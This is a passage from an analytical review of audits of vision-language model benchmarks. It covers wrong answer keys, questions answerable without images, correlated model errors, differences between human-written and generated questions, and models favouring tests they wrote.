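The spatial reasoning group lost 42.07% of its questions, and nearly all of those removed came from the two MME-RealWorld sets. Many images in those sets are too coarse to show the object the question is about.

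GPT-5.2 examined only questions that every model got wrong, so the last column is not an error rate. In VQA v2, these were about 1% of the questions. Guo found disputed answers for 19% of that dataset's questions, most of which GPT-5.2 would not have examined.

GPT-5.2's verdicts are also uncertain. Joshi and colleagues gave it the answer key because models tend to be better at checking answers than at finding them. But a plausible key may lead the model to report seeing details that it can't make out in a blurred image. Its instructions pushed the other way by stating that no current leading model had answered the question correctly and that it should reject the key when in doubt. The team accepted losing some good questions because it had plenty to choose from. It doesn't report how often human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.2, so it's unclear how many of the 420 discarded MMMU-Pro questions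 were valid but hard.

### Why some scores went up

The last step selects questions that separate strong models from weak ones. For each question, the team calculated the point-biserial correlation between getting it right and doing well overall:

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average overall score of the models that got the question right, M₀ is the average for those that got it wrong, s is the standard deviation of all the models' scores, and p is the share of models that got it right. A negative value means that weaker models did better on the question, which is often a sign that the question is faulty. Among questions about documents, the best 40% provided about 90% of the discriminating power. On average, the selected set takes a thirteenth of the computing time of the original datasets.

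These are the scores of one of the models, GLM-4.1V-9B, at different stages:

| Skill | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 80.0 | 75.6 | 92.4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 25.9 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Mathematics and logic | 31.1 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| General | 76.3 | 56.6 | 54.1 |

The increase in counting scores came from the selection of questions after cleaning. Cleaning itself lowered GLM's counting score by 4.4 points, and most other models' scores too, as the middle column shows. Joshi and colleagues instead attribute the increase to the removal, during cleaning, of wrong answer keys that had penalised correct answers.

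Spatial reasoning is a better example of faults that deflate scores, since GLM gained 11 points there from cleaning alone. But removing questions that every model failed raises every model's score whether or not the questions were faulty, so how much of the gain reflects deflation depends on how reliable GPT-5.2's verdicts are. The fall in the general scores is also hard to interpret. Models can answer many of the removed questions without the image, and those questions are usually easy with it as well, so removing them lowers scores and a 20-point drop doesn't mean the scores were inflated by 20 points.

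### Questions on which the image made no difference

A smaller audit from October 2026 accounts for chance more carefully. Degtiarev and colleagues ran three models with and without images on MMStar, whose builders had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. On 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%), the same number of models answered correctly with the image as without it, so on average the image did not help the models on those questions.

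Some of these ties are coincidences. Suppose that two models get a question right with the image. If two also happen to guess correctly without it, the question counts as a tie even though the text contained no clues. If the blind results had nothing to do with the particular question, the expected share of ties would be

f₀b₀ + f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃

where f₂, for example, is the share of questions that exactly two models get right with the image, and b₂ is the share that exactly two get right without it. Degtiarev and colleagues estimated this by shuffling the blind results among the questions 999 times, keeping the three models' results together. The shuffled results tied on 17.0% of questions on average, and no shuffle reached 20.2%.

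That leaves an excess of 3.2 points, or about 48 questions, which is much smaller than 20.2%. The excess is also steadier than the raw share, since leaving out one model at a time moved the raw share to between 25.5% and 34.4% but the excess only to between 3.6 and 7.7 points.

Even the excess may not consist of questions that models can answer from the text. All three models were wrong on 164 of the 303 questions both with and without the image, and all three were right without the image on only 26. The excess is largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), and there is none in coarse perception, which covers a picture's general content. Degtiarev and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with models using knowledge in place of the image. But mathematics is also hard for small models, and a question that is too hard for all of them also produces a tie.

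The result may also depend on how often the models refuse to guess. GPT-5-nano, one of the three, gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions when the image was missing.

### How much agreement between models proves

The same audit produced the list of 134 possible wrong keys in MMStar, where the models agreed on an option other than the key. All three models gave a readable answer to 117 of these questions, and only two did for the rest. (An early version of the team's program filled in unreadable answers from the key, which cut the list to 12.)

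When two of these models both miss a question, they choose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% after shuffling. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence against an answer key than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 4%. If they choose the same wrong option in 27% of those cases, then 1.7% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they do so in 70% of cases, the figure is 4.2%. Models also tend to find the same questions hard. If both were wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and still chose the same wrong option in 70% of those cases, about 10% of their agreed answers would be wrong.

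This affects any dataset whose builder accepts an answer because models agree on it, including CaptionQA and much of VisualWebInstruct.

### An audit that people checked

*ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) used more human review in its audit of 32,688 questions from 19 multi-image tests. A first filter removed 545 questions that four open models could all answer from a single image. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol then separately answered each remaining question, first from the text alone and then with the images, and compared both answers with the key. If a single image was enough to answer the question, each model also identified that image. A person settled disagreements between the two models.

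| Finding | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| One of the images is enough | 21.2% |
| The question alone is enough | 3.0% |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable | 6.0% |
| Wrong key or faulty scoring | 2.1% |
| Duplicate | 0.5% |

Two human reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 questions. They agreed with the audit in 82.6% of their judgements and with each other on 82.3% of the questions, so the audit was about as reliable as a second reviewer. Because the reviewers disagreed about roughly one question in six, tests like these may not have a precise fault rate.

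Only 3.0% of the questions could be answered from the text, compared with 54% in DatBench, but the two figures come from different tests and different rules. The 3.0% figure required an auditor to judge that the text was sufficient, whereas in DatBench one correct answer from 27 models was often enough. Most of the weakness in these tests comes from the images. One photo may be enough to answer a question that is supposed to require comparing several, and running the models without images can't detect that.

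The marking method also changed the results. Cho and colleagues marked the same answers from 21 models with their own method and with the official programs of eight tests. Accuracy on a single test differed by up to 17.5 points, which is more than many of the effects attributed to faulty questions.

### Do programs write worse tests than people?

The results of these audits can be sorted by where the questions came from, although none of the audits set out to compare automatically generated questions with human-written ones. Madaan and colleagues measured how far above random guessing their models scored when each question came with an unrelated image.

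| Test | Origin of the questions | Points above random |
|---|---|---|
| AI2D | people | 34.9 |
| GQA | a program, from labelled objects | 26 |
| ScienceQA | people, for school lessons | 17.5 |
| TextVQA | people | 12.2 |
| MMMU | people, for exams and textbooks | 11.4 |
| POPE | a program, from labelled objects | near 0 |
| MME | people | near 0 |

Human-written and program-generated tests both appear at the top and bottom of the ranking, so there is no clear pattern by origin. Question design seems to matter more, since POPE and MME both ask yes/no questions with opposite answers about the same image.

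Fault rates don't divide neatly between questions written by programs and by people, either. A program wrote OCR-VQA's questions about book covers from catalogue records, and DatBench's judge removed 5.5% of them. The judge rejected nine in ten of those it examined, which fits the usual problem with catalogues, where a record may give a genre that the cover doesn't show. People wrote the questions in TextVQA, which lost 1.1%, and DocVQA, which lost almost none. But people also wrote the questions in MMMU-Pro and MME-RealWorld, which had some of the highest discard rates.

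The *kind* of leakage does seem to depend on where the questions come from. In Brown and colleagues' stress tests, a text-only model learned many useful patterns from two template-based tests but very few from MMMU's exam questions. (On MMMU it gained 5.4 points under a different scoring rule, about the same as on MMStar.) GPT-4o could still answer about half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. A larger language model raised LLaVA-OneVision's MMMU score more than adding the images did, but on VSI-Bench a larger language model barely changed the score without images. Templates therefore tend to produce patterns that a model can learn from similar questions, while exam questions tend to reward knowledge it already has.

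This comparison includes hardly any questions that a language model wrote from captions or reports, and its program-generated tests mostly use templates. ReXVQA's questions did come from reports, and a text-only model trained on them beat the doctors' average. But no one has written a test by hand from the same X-rays to compare with ReXVQA.

### The same images with different questions

To isolate the effect of automatic generation, a study would need human-written and generated questions about the same images. COCO-QA and the original VQA dataset both use COCO photos, so they allow a rough comparison. On COCO-QA, whose questions a program derived from captions, the model without images scored 37.5%, which is 65% of the best image-using model's 57.8%. On VQA, whose questions people wrote, the model without images scored 48.2%, which is 80% of the best image-using model's 60.4%. The human-written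 set therefore looks easier to answer without the images. However, VQA has many yes/no questions, which are easy to guess, while COCO-QA has none, and the models tested on the two datasets were different.

Singla and colleagues come closer by comparing original and Gemini-written questions about the same 540 images. Without the images, six open models averaged 6.4% on the original questions and between 3.0% and 7.7% on the four generated versions. Generation didn't make these questions easier to answer blind. But Gemini was shown each image and told to write difficult questions that no text-only model could solve, so the result is little evidence about questions written from a caption by a model without the image. The original questions also came from 21 tests, some of which were themselves generated by programs.

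A revision can also change only the options. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes VMCBench, which puts 20 existing datasets into one multiple-choice format. Eight of them already had options, and for these a program replaced the distractors with harder ones while keeping the images and questions. Comparing blind scores before and after would show whether the generated distractors make the answer easier to guess than the originals did. It wouldn't show whether a difference arose because the distractors were generated, since the program was also designed to make them harder.

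No study here isolates automatic generation as the cause of inflated scores. To test this, an experiment could have people and a language model write the same types of question about the same photos, at a similar level of difficulty. Some of the people and some runs of the model would get the photo, and the rest only its caption. Testing models without the photos would then measure leakage, and reviewers who hadn't seen the answer keys could answer from the photos so that their answers could be compared with the keys. This would separate the effect of who wrote the question from the effect of not seeing the image, which existing datasets almost always combine.

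### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

Research on text-only tests gives some idea of what such an experiment might find. *SHELF* (2026) describes a study by Gill and colleagues, who had a model write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The model's questions met the guidelines for the original tests but were easier for models than the human-written ones. If the same were true of image questions, scores on generated tests would be higher even without leakage or wrong answer keys.

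A model may also have an advantage on a test it wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied tests, mainly of machine translation, in which a language model both wrote the inputs and graded the outputs. Each model ranked itself first. Both the writing and the grading contributed to this bias. It persisted when the team told the models to make the inputs more varied, because each model's texts kept a recognisable style.

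In *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations, GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 models when it had generated the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other models' ranks hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. Humans did not check the second set, but the pattern suggests that the conversations mainly favor the model that generated them.

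A generated test can therefore be reliable for some comparisons and not for others. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) evaluated systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Search settings ranked in much the same order on generated questions as on human-labelled ones, but answering models did not consistently do so. The team suspects that the generated questions tested a somewhat different task and that their style favoured some models. A developer comparing two image encoders attached to the same language model might likewise get a fair result from a generated test, but a ranking that includes the model that wrote the questions would need more caution.
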